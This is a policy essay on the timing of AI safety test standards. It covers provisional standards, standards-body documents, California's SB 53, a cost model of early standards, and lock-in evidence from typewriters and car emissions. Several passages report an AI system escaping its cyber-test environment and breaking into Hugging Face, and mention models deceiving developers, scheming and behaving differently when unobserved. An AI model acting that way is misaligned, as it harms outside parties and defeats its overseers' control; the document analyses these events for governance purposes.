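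Taylor is now chief executive of Axiomatic AI and wants the public tools to include formal reasoning checks, so he may have a commercial interest in the purchasing rules he recommends. That is a reason to examine the details, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. He also opposes a rival proposal from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded standards body that would test models developers submit voluntarily. That proposal would favour the largest companies, and Taylor objects that it puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured.

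Taylor answers the worry about helping adversaries by pointing to cryptography, where the algorithms that protect federal systems are public and people trust them partly for that reason. The comparison is limited because a test loses much of its value once a model has trained on its tasks. A good encryption algorithm stays secure after publication because its users keep their keys secret. The closer equivalent would be to publish the method, metric and pass mark but keep the tasks secret, which would still let outsiders criticise most of what matters.

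Taylor's other model is mathematics, where anyone can check an AI system's formal proof within minutes. Safety tests are rarely as conclusive as a correct proof, because a failed attack may only show that the tester wrote a poor prompt. Taylor partly allows for this by asking CAISI to report what a system does reliably, where it fails, and how much remains unmeasured. A public test with such a report would be less likely to give false assurance than one that reported only a pass.

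The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing limits in today's tests and in how the United States governs new risks, which is also the worry behind the proposal. Those who would wait could agree that the tests are limited, but they disagree with Taylor about whether publishing weak tests is a good way to make them stronger.

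### Would a common test have prevented the break-ins?

The usual kind of external test probably would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Outside evaluators have mostly tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo offers embedded evaluation itself, so the conclusion suits it, but a test at the end of development cannot prevent something that happens earlier.

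The kind of test also matters. OpenAI's system was already taking a cyber test when it broke into Hugging Face. Standardizing that test might have made the score more comparable, but a score for hacking ability doesn't show whether the model will stay inside the test environment. That depends on the model's behaviour and on how well the environment is sealed, who monitors it and how quickly they notice a problem. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes the general point that risks from frontier models depend on how developers use and govern them internally. It recommends continuous assessment of how AI agents are monitored, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly.

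Defenders of early standards can adapt their proposal to this. Taylor compares current practice to testing a computer chip only at the end of the production line, and wants measurement at each stage of development. A standard could require a short cyber test at set points during training, and a better-sealed environment for any model that scored above a certain level. It could also specify how testers must isolate a model and whom they must tell if it escapes. Such rules might have helped OpenAI prepare better, or at least find the intrusion sooner. Nobody can show this, because it depends on whether the test would have flagged the model before the incident and whether OpenAI would have followed the rules properly.

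Rules about isolating and monitoring models are mostly process standards. Someone who wants to wait for better measurements can accept them, since they don't require a valid measure of how dangerous a model is. They can also accept much of the criticism of Executive Order 14409, because secret criteria are a reason to publish, which is a much smaller step than standardizing. The government could publish its threshold now without asking any standards body to adopt it, and developers could publish the test results behind their release decisions.

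Supporters of delay can also argue that an early standard might have made the summer's events worse. Suppose a standard from early 2026 had required a cyber test of the final model. A developer could have complied fully and had a certificate to show its customers, even though it had lost control of an earlier version during testing. The committee would then have had to revise a rule that companies had just spent money to meet.

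Publication alone would not make the results comparable, however, because each company could still use its own test unless someone got them all to use the same one. The case for early standards is strongest where several developers already measure roughly the same thing and differ only in conventions, such as how many attempts a model gets or how to report uncertainty. The case is weaker for a test of whether a model will behave well when it believes nobody is watching, because a committee would be choosing between methods that may all be wrong.

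## The case for provisional standards, and how they work

Under both arguments so far, an early test standard would probably contain mistakes. A provisional standard is meant to provide a public test soon, with an expiry date or planned review to limit how long its mistakes last.

A provisional standard can also produce evidence. If every developer runs the same cyber test for two years, researchers can compare the scores with what the models later did in real use and find out where the test is misleading. But somebody has to collect that evidence and be able to change the standard easily. Otherwise, a provisional standard is no different in practice from any other early standard.

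### Planned adaptation and temporary laws

The idea comes from older fields of regulation. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US federal programmes that kept their rules in line with new knowledge. They reserved the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that both committed in advance to reconsider a rule from scratch and worked systematically to gather new facts for the review.

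Of the 32 initiatives McCray and colleagues examined, only five qualified. The researchers excluded more than half early, either because they could not confirm that agencies had carried out the initiatives or because the initiatives made no substantive changes to existing rules. Some of the rest changed rules without gathering new evidence. The highway safety agency published studies of how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.

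Air pollution limits are the fullest example of provisional standards. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review the science behind its main air quality limits every five years. The early limits on particulate matter covered all airborne particles, because policymakers worried about visible black smoke. When studies linked ill health most strongly to smaller particles, the agency switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later to those under 2.5. The reviews therefore corrected what the agency measured as well as the limit. AI safety tests may well need the same kind of correction, since many of the doubts about them concern construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

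Congress also provided extra money for a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that planned reviews create demand for such research. Once an agency presents a rule as final, researchers and their funders have little reason to check whether it was right. If so, a provisional standard should divert less effort from work on better methods than a permanent one would.

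Air safety regulation has no fixed schedule for reviewing its rules. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to adopt them. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft had failed in flight and critics charged that the manufacturer, the aviation agency and the White House had resisted the board's recommendations. In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule.

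In *The Innovation State*, the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás (2015) takes a similar position about legislation. She observes that regulators seek a kind of legal certainty that does not fit well with innovation. When regulators can't make informed predictions about a new product, she recommends temporary rules that they test and review systematically. One version is experimental legislation, which applies a temporary rule to a limited group or area so that the legislature can evaluate it before extending it. In some cases, such as driverless cars and social robots, she would instead delay regulation until more information is available.

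### What standards bodies can issue

The international standards bodies have two kinds of document for subjects that are not ready for a full standard, and the European bodies have a third. The terms below come from the current rules of ISO/IEC (2026) and of CEN, one of the European bodies.

| Document | Who approves it | How long it lasts | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Technical Specification | Two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote | First review within five years; no maximum life | The committee confirms, revises or withdraws it |
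| ISO/IEC Publicly Available Specification | A simple majority of the participating national bodies that vote | Six years at most | The committee converts it into another document, or it lapses automatically |
| CEN Workshop Agreement | The participants in an open workshop | Three years, renewable to a maximum of six | CEN's technical board decides on its withdrawal |

A committee can use a Technical Specification when a subject is still under development, or when a draft has failed to win enough support as a full standard. Suppose 30 participating national bodies vote on a cyber test, 21 for and 9 against. The test would fail as an International Standard because more than a quarter of the votes are negative, but it would pass as a Technical Specification. A Publicly Available Specification, which is meant for urgent market needs, would need only 16 votes. A committee can create one by adopting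 a document that an outside organisation has already published, so AISI's cyber test could become an international document this way.

A Technical Specification may not be very provisional, because the committee can confirm it any number of times, for up to 12 years each. Only the Publicly Available Specification has a fixed maximum lifespan. Committees may revise either document early, but they don't have to, even when a test stops working.

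ISO/IEC also lets committees publish competing specifications on the same subject. This fits Collingridge's advice to keep several options open, but it could leave buyers without a common score.

CEN does not allow Workshop Agreements to deal with safety, although they otherwise seem ideal for AI safety tests. CEN-CENELEC (2024) recommends them for cases where new solutions are not stable enough for a European standard. KAN, a German occupational safety body, had campaigned for the restriction. Its *Revised CEN-CENELEC guide on workshop agreements* explains that a workshop doesn't have to reach consensus or involve the public, so its document may not reflect the views of everyone affected. Workshops also may not govern matters that EU legislation covers. They could perhaps agree on a file format for test logs, but not on a test of whether a model is safe to release.

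### Drafts, codes and laws

NIST often publishes its guidelines as drafts for public comment. For example, it released a first draft of its guideline on the misuse of powerful models in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. A draft binds nobody, so NIST can correct it easily. But it has no expiry date, so it can remain a draft for years while companies treat it as the accepted method.

A code of practice can carry more legal weight. Under the EU's AI Act, developers can rely on the general-purpose AI code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply until a harmonised standard is available. The Act gives the Commission's AI Office the job of encouraging and facilitating revisions as appropriate, particularly as standards emerge, but sets no date for them. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter, however, must reassess their own safety frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner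 if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate.

Legislatures can put an end date in the law itself. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the US Department of Energy test advanced models and use the results to propose permanent rules. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Congress has not passed the bill, and a year after its introduction, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) still cited "inaction by Congress".

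A sunset clause can also end a restriction on regulators. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from June 2026 that would override state laws on AI development for three years. If the bill passed and Congress took no further action, the states would regain their powers at the end of that period.

A fourth method is to let an agency change a threshold without a new law. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than a set amount of computation is presumed to pose systemic risk. The European Commission can change that amount, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required an agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation.

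### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires developers to disclose what they do rather than run particular tests. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), most of the duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, and what would make it update the framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

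When such a company releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months. Any developer of a frontier model must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will produce an anonymised report on these incidents each year.

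A committee writing a test standard would need much of this information, such as which thresholds companies use and which dangers their tests miss. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government the power to verify their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 53 with laws in New York and Illinois that also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The disclosures are limited as evidence, however, because companies publish summaries, can redact them to protect security or trade secrets, and still use different tests.

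The law's review provisions are fairly weak. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It can't change them itself, so the Legislature would have to pass an amendment. In *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department set a deadline of 1 June 2026 for public input, which passed before OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face break-in.

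That break-in exposed a gap that the yearly review doesn't address. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can count without an injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company during a cyber test would probably not qualify.

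Newsom's order of 18 September asked for advice on widening the definition to cover the recent incidents. Two months later, the state published its recommendations. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include wider incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. Most of these would need new legislation. The response was quick, but Newsom chose to act, and SB 53 would not have required a less interested governor to do the same.

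SB 53 contains one narrow revision trigger. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's own. If the federal rule stops meeting the conditions for equivalence, the office must withdraw that permission.

A newer law, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency more freedom. Under the law, which Newsom signed in September, the agency will designate independent organisations to verify AI systems. The agency must review its criteria regularly and revise them as appropriate, without going back to the Legislature. The organisations propose their own benchmarks and methods, and report on them every year. The statutory deadline for the criteria is January 2028, but Newsom's order brought it forward to 1 May 2027. Developers don't have to use these organisations, so the amount of evidence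 the scheme produces will depend on how many do.

### A worked revision trigger

A provisional standard might, for example, use 100 secret cyber tasks. A model that solved fewer than 50 would receive a lower-tier certificate and need only ordinary safeguards, while one that solved 50 or more would need stricter safeguards before release. The standard could go wrong if models became too capable for the tasks or if the tasks missed a dangerous ability, so it would need a trigger for review in each case.

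| | Models outgrow the test | The test misses a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Measured event | More than half of the new models tested in the past six months solve over 90 tasks, counting at least six models from three developers | A model with a lower-tier certificate breaks into an outside system without permission |
| Who declares it | A national testing institute, within 10 working days of the result that meets the condition | The same institute, within 30 days of the incident report |
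| Deadline for a revised test | Six months | Three months |
| What applies until then | The standard stays in force, but certificates state that it no longer separates the strongest models | The institute stops lower-tier certificates, and all new models need the stricter safeguards |
| If the committee misses the deadline | Any model that solves over 90 tasks needs an individual assessment before release | The stricter safeguards also apply to models that already have certificates |

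Using a majority of models guards against chance. If the tasks are equally hard and the results independent, a model that solves 85 tasks on average would exceed 90 about 5.5% of the time. The chance that at least four of six such models would do so is about 1 in 8,000. Leaked tasks could raise the scores together and set off the trigger, but a leaked test needs replacing anyway.

Six months is a compromise. ISO/IEC requires an eight-week ballot for either kind of specification, which leaves about four months to write and check new tasks. But over the six months, the length of cyber task that the best models can complete would grow about 2.4-fold, at AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months. The committee would therefore have to write tasks well beyond the ability of the models that set off the trigger, or start again almost immediately.

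The incident trigger is harder to apply because someone has to establish what happened. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. An institute that can suspend certificates should have its own budget and a choice of models. Even so, 30 days might be too short for a full investigation. The institute could declare the trigger met once it thinks a certified model was probably responsible, and lift the restrictions if it turns out to be wrong.

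The institute should also be independent of the committee, as in the programmes that McCray and colleagues studied. Neither the institute nor a regulator can order an ISO committee to finish a revision, so the trigger has to be in the law or purchasing rule that refers to the standard. If the committee is late, the regulator can at least stop accepting certificates based on that standard.

Neither trigger would catch a danger that nobody had thought to test. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, gives the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, which did not cover scheming, though OpenAI's later models showed signs of it. Critics fault company policies for lacking clear mechanisms for regular updates. Pistillo wants standards bodies to maintain a regularly updated list of precursory capabilities, the smaller skills that a model needs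 before it can do something highly dangerous. A fixed yearly review could compare the standard with such a list even if no trigger had fired.

### Uncertainty, lobbying and lapses

Companies may object that they can't plan around a standard that keeps changing. A testing firm that has spent a year training staff and getting accredited will want to use the test for much longer than a year. McCray and colleagues ask whether it is fair to make people comply with a rule that may soon be softened or removed, and they suspect many firms would prefer a poor rule to a changing one.

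Some of this cost is unavoidable, but the standards body can reduce it by publishing the review dates and triggers in advance and by keeping certificates valid for a fixed period after an ordinary revision. ISO/IEC similarly uses stability dates to tell users how long a committee expects to leave a document unchanged. In the United States, waiting for a permanent standard doesn't give developers much certainty either, because the government's threshold for cyber capabilities is secret.

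Each renewal also gives companies another chance to weaken the standard. A large developer can send engineers and lawyers to every review, while a small safety group may struggle to attend one. McCray and colleagues speculate that this is why public-interest groups have not campaigned for planned adaptation, even though they often criticise existing rules. Publishing an independent assessment of the evidence before the committee meets would make a weak revision harder to defend, but it wouldn't stop the lobbying. Permanent standards attract lobbying too, mostly at the start, when outsiders know least about the test.

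The rule that applies if the committee can't agree on a revision may matter more. If the standard expires, a company that opposes it only has to delay the committee. If stricter safeguards apply instead, the company has a reason to help finish the revision, but people who prefer those safeguards may delay it.

A legislature may also let a useful rule lapse without meaning to. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had an expiry date, and Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025. The federal draft from June would extend the law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A rule with a fixed review date instead of an expiry date stays in force if nobody acts, which prevents accidental lapses but can also keep a bad rule in place.

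For AI tests, a legislature could let the tasks and pass mark expire on a set date but keep the duty to test models and publish the results. If the committee were late in replacing them, developers would have to choose their own tests again and nobody could issue a certificate, but the public would still see the results.

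## What the choice of timing depends on

Choosing when to set a standard means weighing harm in the next few years against harm later. An early standard may prevent some harm while researchers work on a better test, but it may also delay the switch to that test. A simple model shows how large each effect must be for setting a standard now to be better than waiting.

### A simple model

Suppose AI systems would cause one unit of harm every year without a test standard. An early standard directly prevents a share r of that harm, for example by stopping the release of some dangerous models. It also adds a share a through false assurance, because people rely on certificates for models that aren't safe. The net share it removes is n = r − a. A mature standard, which uses sound measurements, removes a larger share, R.

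Each share is relative to what would have happened without the standard. In the NIST report *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) explains why comparing the years before and after a standard isn't enough. If incidents fell from 100 a year to 80 after a standard took effect, but would have fallen to 85 anyway, the standard prevented only five a year.

If nobody sets an early standard, the mature method arrives after T years and everyone adopts it immediately. An early standard brings that arrival forward by m years, where m is positive if the standard gives researchers useful data and negative if it crowds out their work. Lock-in then delays the switch to the mature method by s years after it arrives. The net delay compared with waiting is therefore s − m years.

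For the first T years, acting now removes n units of harm a year and waiting removes none, so acting now gets ahead by nT. During the net delay, people who waited would already have the mature standard, which removes R a year, while people who acted early would still be removing only n. Acting now therefore gives back (R − n)(s − m). After that the two are the same, so acting now is better when:

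nT > (R − n)(s − m)

If the early standard speeds up research by more than lock-in delays the switch, the net delay is negative, so the right-hand side becomes a second gain.

Dividing both sides by R − n gives nT / (R − n), the longest net delay that an early standard can cause without being worse than waiting. This limit equals the original wait if the early standard is half as good as the mature one, and a third of that wait if it is a quarter as good.

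### Worked cases

In an illustrative case, T = 3 years, R = 0.60, r = 0.20 and a = 0.05, so n = 0.15. Nobody has measured these values for an AI safety standard.

| Case | Lock-in (s) | Research speed-up (m) | Net delay | Gain in first 3 years | Loss during net delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even | 1 year | 0 | 1 year | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Long lock-in | 5 years | 0 | 5 years | 0.45 | 2.25 | −1.8 |
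| Short lock-in, faster research | 1.5 years | 1 year | 0.5 years | 0.45 | 0.225 | +0.225 |

Acting now adds the equivalent of almost two years of unregulated harm if lock-in is long, but prevents less than three months' worth if lock-in is short and research is faster. Unless the early standard speeds up the switch overall, it can't gain more than 0.45 units, but its losses keep growing for as long as people stay with the old test.

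This matters for provisional standards, which are meant to keep s small. Suppose a review that works leaves a net delay of six months, and a review that fails leaves one of five years. The standard then gains 0.225 units if the review works and loses 1.8 if it fails, so reviews would have to work eight times out of nine to break even.

False assurance alone can make acting now the worse choice. If a is greater than r, the early standard does more harm than good while it is in force, and acting now is worse than waiting for any net delay of zero or more. With a = 0.25, for example, n is −0.05, and acting now is 0.15 units worse than waiting even if everyone switches the moment the mature method arrives. Acting now could still be better, but only if it brought the switch forward by nearly three months overall.

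### What the model leaves out

Harm probably won't stay constant. If it rises over time, waiting looks better, because the net delay comes later, when harm is greater. If harm doubled every year, the break-even net delay in the example would fall from 12 months to a little over four. Rapid progress in AI raises the harm from lock-in by more than it raises the benefit of an early standard, although people often cite it as a reason to act now. Giving less weight to harm in the distant future favours setting a standard early.

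The case for setting a standard early is stronger when the harm it might prevent is irreversible, provided the early standard does more good than harm. If a developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, the copies can't be recalled, even if a better test is available three years later. But if the developer published the model because it had passed a weak test, the early standard does more harm because the release can't be undone.

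Compliance costs favour waiting, because companies start paying them T years sooner if the standard is set early. If complying with either standard costs 0.05 units a year, the break-even net delay falls to eight months. Paying to retrain staff and replace software when the standard changes would reduce it further.

Nobody knows how long a mature method will take, and this uncertainty mostly favours acting now, because research can overrun by much more than it can finish early. Suppose the method has a three-in-four chance of taking three years and a one-in-four chance of taking 15. The average is six years, which doubles the acceptable net delay to two years. However, a test used for 15 years is probably harder to replace than one used for three. A committee might also learn something about how long the method will take by waiting a few months to see how the research goes.

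The model also uses a single standard for all harm. In practice, a standards body could adopt a cyber test now and delay a test of whether models behave well when unobserved. That favours adopting at least some tests now, because each has to meet only its own condition. But several committees working at once would compete for the same few experts, and the tests that aren't ready might take longer to develop.

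### The value of being able to wait

Economists often treat the freedom to postpone a decision as valuable in itself, like a financial option. Pindyck (2001) applied this approach, known as real options, to pollution in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. Irreversible damage is a reason to act now, while a policy's unrecoverable (sunk) costs are a reason to wait, because later information may show that the spending was unnecessary.

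In his main example, a policy costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year. In ten years that figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and the policy will be worth adopting then only if the figure is $30. By an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the policy is worth adopting now, for a net gain of about $500 million. But waiting ten years and then deciding is worth $87 million more.

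Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. If the pollutant decays at 1% a year instead of 2%, so that the damage lasts longer, acting now is better by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if the government can recover 90% of the cost by cancelling the policy after ten years. The two choices are equal when it can recover about 75%.

A provisional standard is an attempt to make a policy recoverable in this way. Its advantage depends on whether people can drop it, and when it expires, testing firms won't get back the money they spent on training.

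Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive in this example. When Pindyck widened the range of future damage to between $0 and $40, with the same average, the advantage of waiting rose to $506 million. This is because society regrets having paid for the policy only if the damage turns out to be low, and a wider range increases that regret. So in a debate about AI standards, the possibility that harm will be much worse than expected does not by itself justify acting now. It supports acting now if it raises the average estimate or if the harm is irreversible.

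Pindyck assumes that information arrives over time whatever the government does. An early test standard might change how much researchers learn, so the simple model needs m.

### Switching costs and experiments

Lock-in can happen because many products are more useful when other people use compatible ones. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) studied competition between a new technology and one that already has many users. If people have to switch gradually, the first to switch are hurt most by being incompatible with everyone else, so they may keep the old technology even when the new one is better. Economists call this excess inertia. The first developer to adopt a new cyber test would have a similar problem, since it couldn't compare its score with anyone else's.

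Switching can also happen too fast, which Farrell and Saloner call excess momentum. People who choose the new technology may ignore the harm to existing users, whom they leave stranded with the old one. Having many users can therefore lead to lock-in, but doesn't necessarily.

Their model assumes that the new technology arrives unexpectedly, as the seminar paper *Notes on "Installed Base and Compatibility"* (2009) points out, but AI testers expect to replace their tests. A regulator could require everyone to move to the new version on the same date, so that nobody has to go first. That should make s smaller than in a market where each user decides alone.

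Caoui's *Estimating the Costs of Standardization* models the switch from 35mm film to digital, which required cinemas to buy new projectors and distributors to supply digital films. It estimates that excess inertia reduced economic surplus by 16% compared with the best possible path, and that network effects accounted for 41% of that loss.

*Standardization and Experimentation* (Choi, 1994) comes closest to addressing when to set a standard. In its model, two users choose between two incompatible technologies, and nobody learns how good a technology is until someone has used it. If the users agree on one immediately, they are compatible from the start but learn nothing about the other. They can instead each try a different one and hope to settle on the better one later, but by then each has invested in its own choice, and they may never settle on the same one.

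Choi finds that users agree on a common technology earlier than would be best for society. They experiment too little because they expect later convergence to fail too often. He also finds, in a simplified version of his model, that experiments are worth more when the quality of one technology reveals little about the quality of the other. This suggests that a committee loses little by choosing early between two versions of the same cyber test, but may lose a lot if the choice is between completely different ways of testing for deception.

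Choi's model supports the worry about premature standards, but he assumes that users lose only compatibility while they experiment. If unsafe AI systems are causing harm in the meantime, experimenting has a bigger downside than his model allows for. He also assumes that users start with identical preferences and no investment in either technology, which isn't true of AI companies that already have their own tests.

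### Models of when to regulate AI

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) also model how fast society should adopt AI when it may turn out to be harmful. They conclude that adoption should be gradual, because some industries won't be able to stop using the technology if a disaster happens. Adoption speeds up as time passes without a disaster and people become more confident that the technology is safe. In one illustration, AI has a 20% chance of being disastrous, the disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries using AI could not switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if AI raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

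Faster growth calls for slower adoption in this example because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too quickly when they don't bear all the harm they cause, and that temporarily banning AI from the most dangerous uses can help. They warn that these conclusions depend on their assumptions. The most important one here is that society learns about the danger as time passes, however widely it uses AI.

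Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption. In his two-period model, people may discover harm only through real use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. He compares this with laboratory learning, which doesn't require real use. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best first-period adoption rate. An optimist here is someone who already expects the benefits to exceed the damage.

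| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| Learning in a laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

A pessimist may want faster adoption because what people learn from using AI is worth a short-term loss. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 2. Without learning, AI is worth adopting only if the chance of harm is below 50%. But if one period of full use would show whether AI is harmful, and people could then stop using it, the limit rises to about 67% over two equally weighted periods.

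Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both ways of learning. They assume that a company can't reverse its expansion, may know more than the regulator, and may care less about harm to others. The policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how far the company can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information arrives. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon. A provisional standard needs the same property, since a promise to revise it means little if the authority will later prefer to leave it unchanged.

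These three papers are about how fast to expand AI, which is a different decision from when to standardize a test. A government could make waiting for better measurements less harmful by slowing the release of new models in the meantime. Limiting the speed of expansion requires an agreed measure of how far AI has expanded, and for dangerous abilities that measure might itself require a test standard.

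Gans's distinction is the most useful for the simple model. If researchers can validate a cyber test in a laboratory, T may shorten even without a standard. If they can validate it only against how models behave in real use, they need the comparable scores that an early standard would supply.

### The facts that would decide it

There is little direct evidence on any of these quantities. Lane found very little work that evaluates whether standards achieve their goals, and even less on standards for emerging technologies. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from other fields, and it needs to answer five questions:

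- How long do people keep using a test after a better one is available?
- Do weak certificates do more harm than having no certificate?
- Do early standards help researchers improve their measurements, or draw effort away from better methods?
- How much harm happens while people wait for a validated test, and how long does the wait last?
- Do the responsible bodies revise provisional rules on time?

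## How early test methods persist: evidence from product safety

Measuring lock-in requires knowing when a better test method was ready and when people switched to it. The time between those dates is the delay s in the simple model. A test's age is not enough to show lock-in, because a test that has been in use for thirty years may still be the best available.

Some of the best evidence comes from cars, because regulators have tested them for decades and researchers can compare the test results with what happens on the road.

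### Why tests are hard to replace

Laboratories buy equipment for a particular test and train their staff to run it, so a new test makes some of that spending worthless. Manufacturers also tune their products to the test. If a car's engine is most efficient at the speeds in the official test, the manufacturer can lose its advantage when those speeds change, even though the car is no worse on the road.

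Past results also make a test hard to replace, because results from a new test can't be compared directly with those for older products. Railways had a similar problem with gauge, the distance between the rails. According to EH.net's *Path Dependence*, new lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another, and existing railways were reluctant to change gauge unless their neighbours did.

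A law can make a test harder to replace by naming it and setting a limit in its units. Replacing the test then means choosing a new limit, and those affected will argue about how strict it should be. Firms that do well on the old test also have a reason to defend it, and they often know more about it than the officials who would have to replace it.

### The QWERTY debate

The best-known example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that small early events had decided which layout everyone would use. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his machine in the years after 1867 so that its typebars would jam less often. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and made the last changes to the layout. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more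 than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam, and another keyboard's main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Even so, by the mid-1890s the industry was rapidly settling on QWERTY.

David gave three reasons for this:

- Technical interrelatedness: a typist's skill was useful only on a matching keyboard.
- Economies of scale: as more typists learned QWERTY, it became cheaper for employers to use, which encouraged more typists to learn it.
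- Quasi-irreversible investment: typists could not easily retrain, while manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply. So the manufacturers adapted to the typists.

David compared the process to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and after each draw you put the ball back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance that the next is red rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after a second red it is 3/4. David cited a proof by Brian Arthur and colleagues that, if the advantage of being ahead grows without limit, one colour's share eventually approaches 100%, though nobody can tell at the start which colour it will be.

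David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system", QWERTY. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented a different layout in 1932, and David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing on that layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, disputed that conclusion. They reviewed records of typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the history of competition between keyboards. They found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout, and thought it was about as good as any alternative. David later defended the wider theory in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, arguing that its policy implications were subtler than his critics presumed.

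If David is right, a committee that adopts an AI test early may be making a lasting choice, even if the test has only a slight lead and nobody thinks it is the best. Liebowitz and Margolis's reply implies that a test's age is very weak evidence of lock-in. To show lock-in, someone has to show that the alternative is enough of an improvement to be worth the cost of switching. For the typewriter, that depends on disputed typing experiments. The evidence is much better for car emissions, because researchers can compare results from both the old test and its replacement with the fuel that drivers actually use.

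### Europe's driving cycle

European laboratories measure a car's emissions by putting it on rollers and driving it through a fixed sequence of speeds called a driving cycle. The old cycle was at first meant to represent driving in cities such as Paris or Rome. Regulators later added a faster section for driving outside cities, and from 2000 they stopped letting the engine idle for 40 seconds before measurement began, according to TransportPolicy.net's page on the New European Driving Cycle. The final version took 20 minutes, covered 11 kilometres and averaged 34 kilometres an hour.

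The rollers must imitate the resistance a car would meet on a road. Manufacturers usually measure this resistance by letting the car coast in neutral from about 100 kilometres an hour until it stops. A manufacturer could lower the measured resistance with specially prepared tyres or very low-friction oil. In *Closing the gap* (2016), the European Commission's Scientific Advice Mechanism called the resistance measurement the largest single source of uncertainty in a car's official carbon dioxide figure.

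*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research organisation the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compared official carbon dioxide figures with road data on about 1.3 million cars from eight countries. The average new car emitted about 8% more on the road than in the test in 2001, and 39% more in 2017. Over the same period, average official emissions fell by 30%, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, while estimated road emissions fell by only 10%. A later ICCT analysis, *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), gives a gap of 4% in 2001, rising to a peak of about 37% in 2016.

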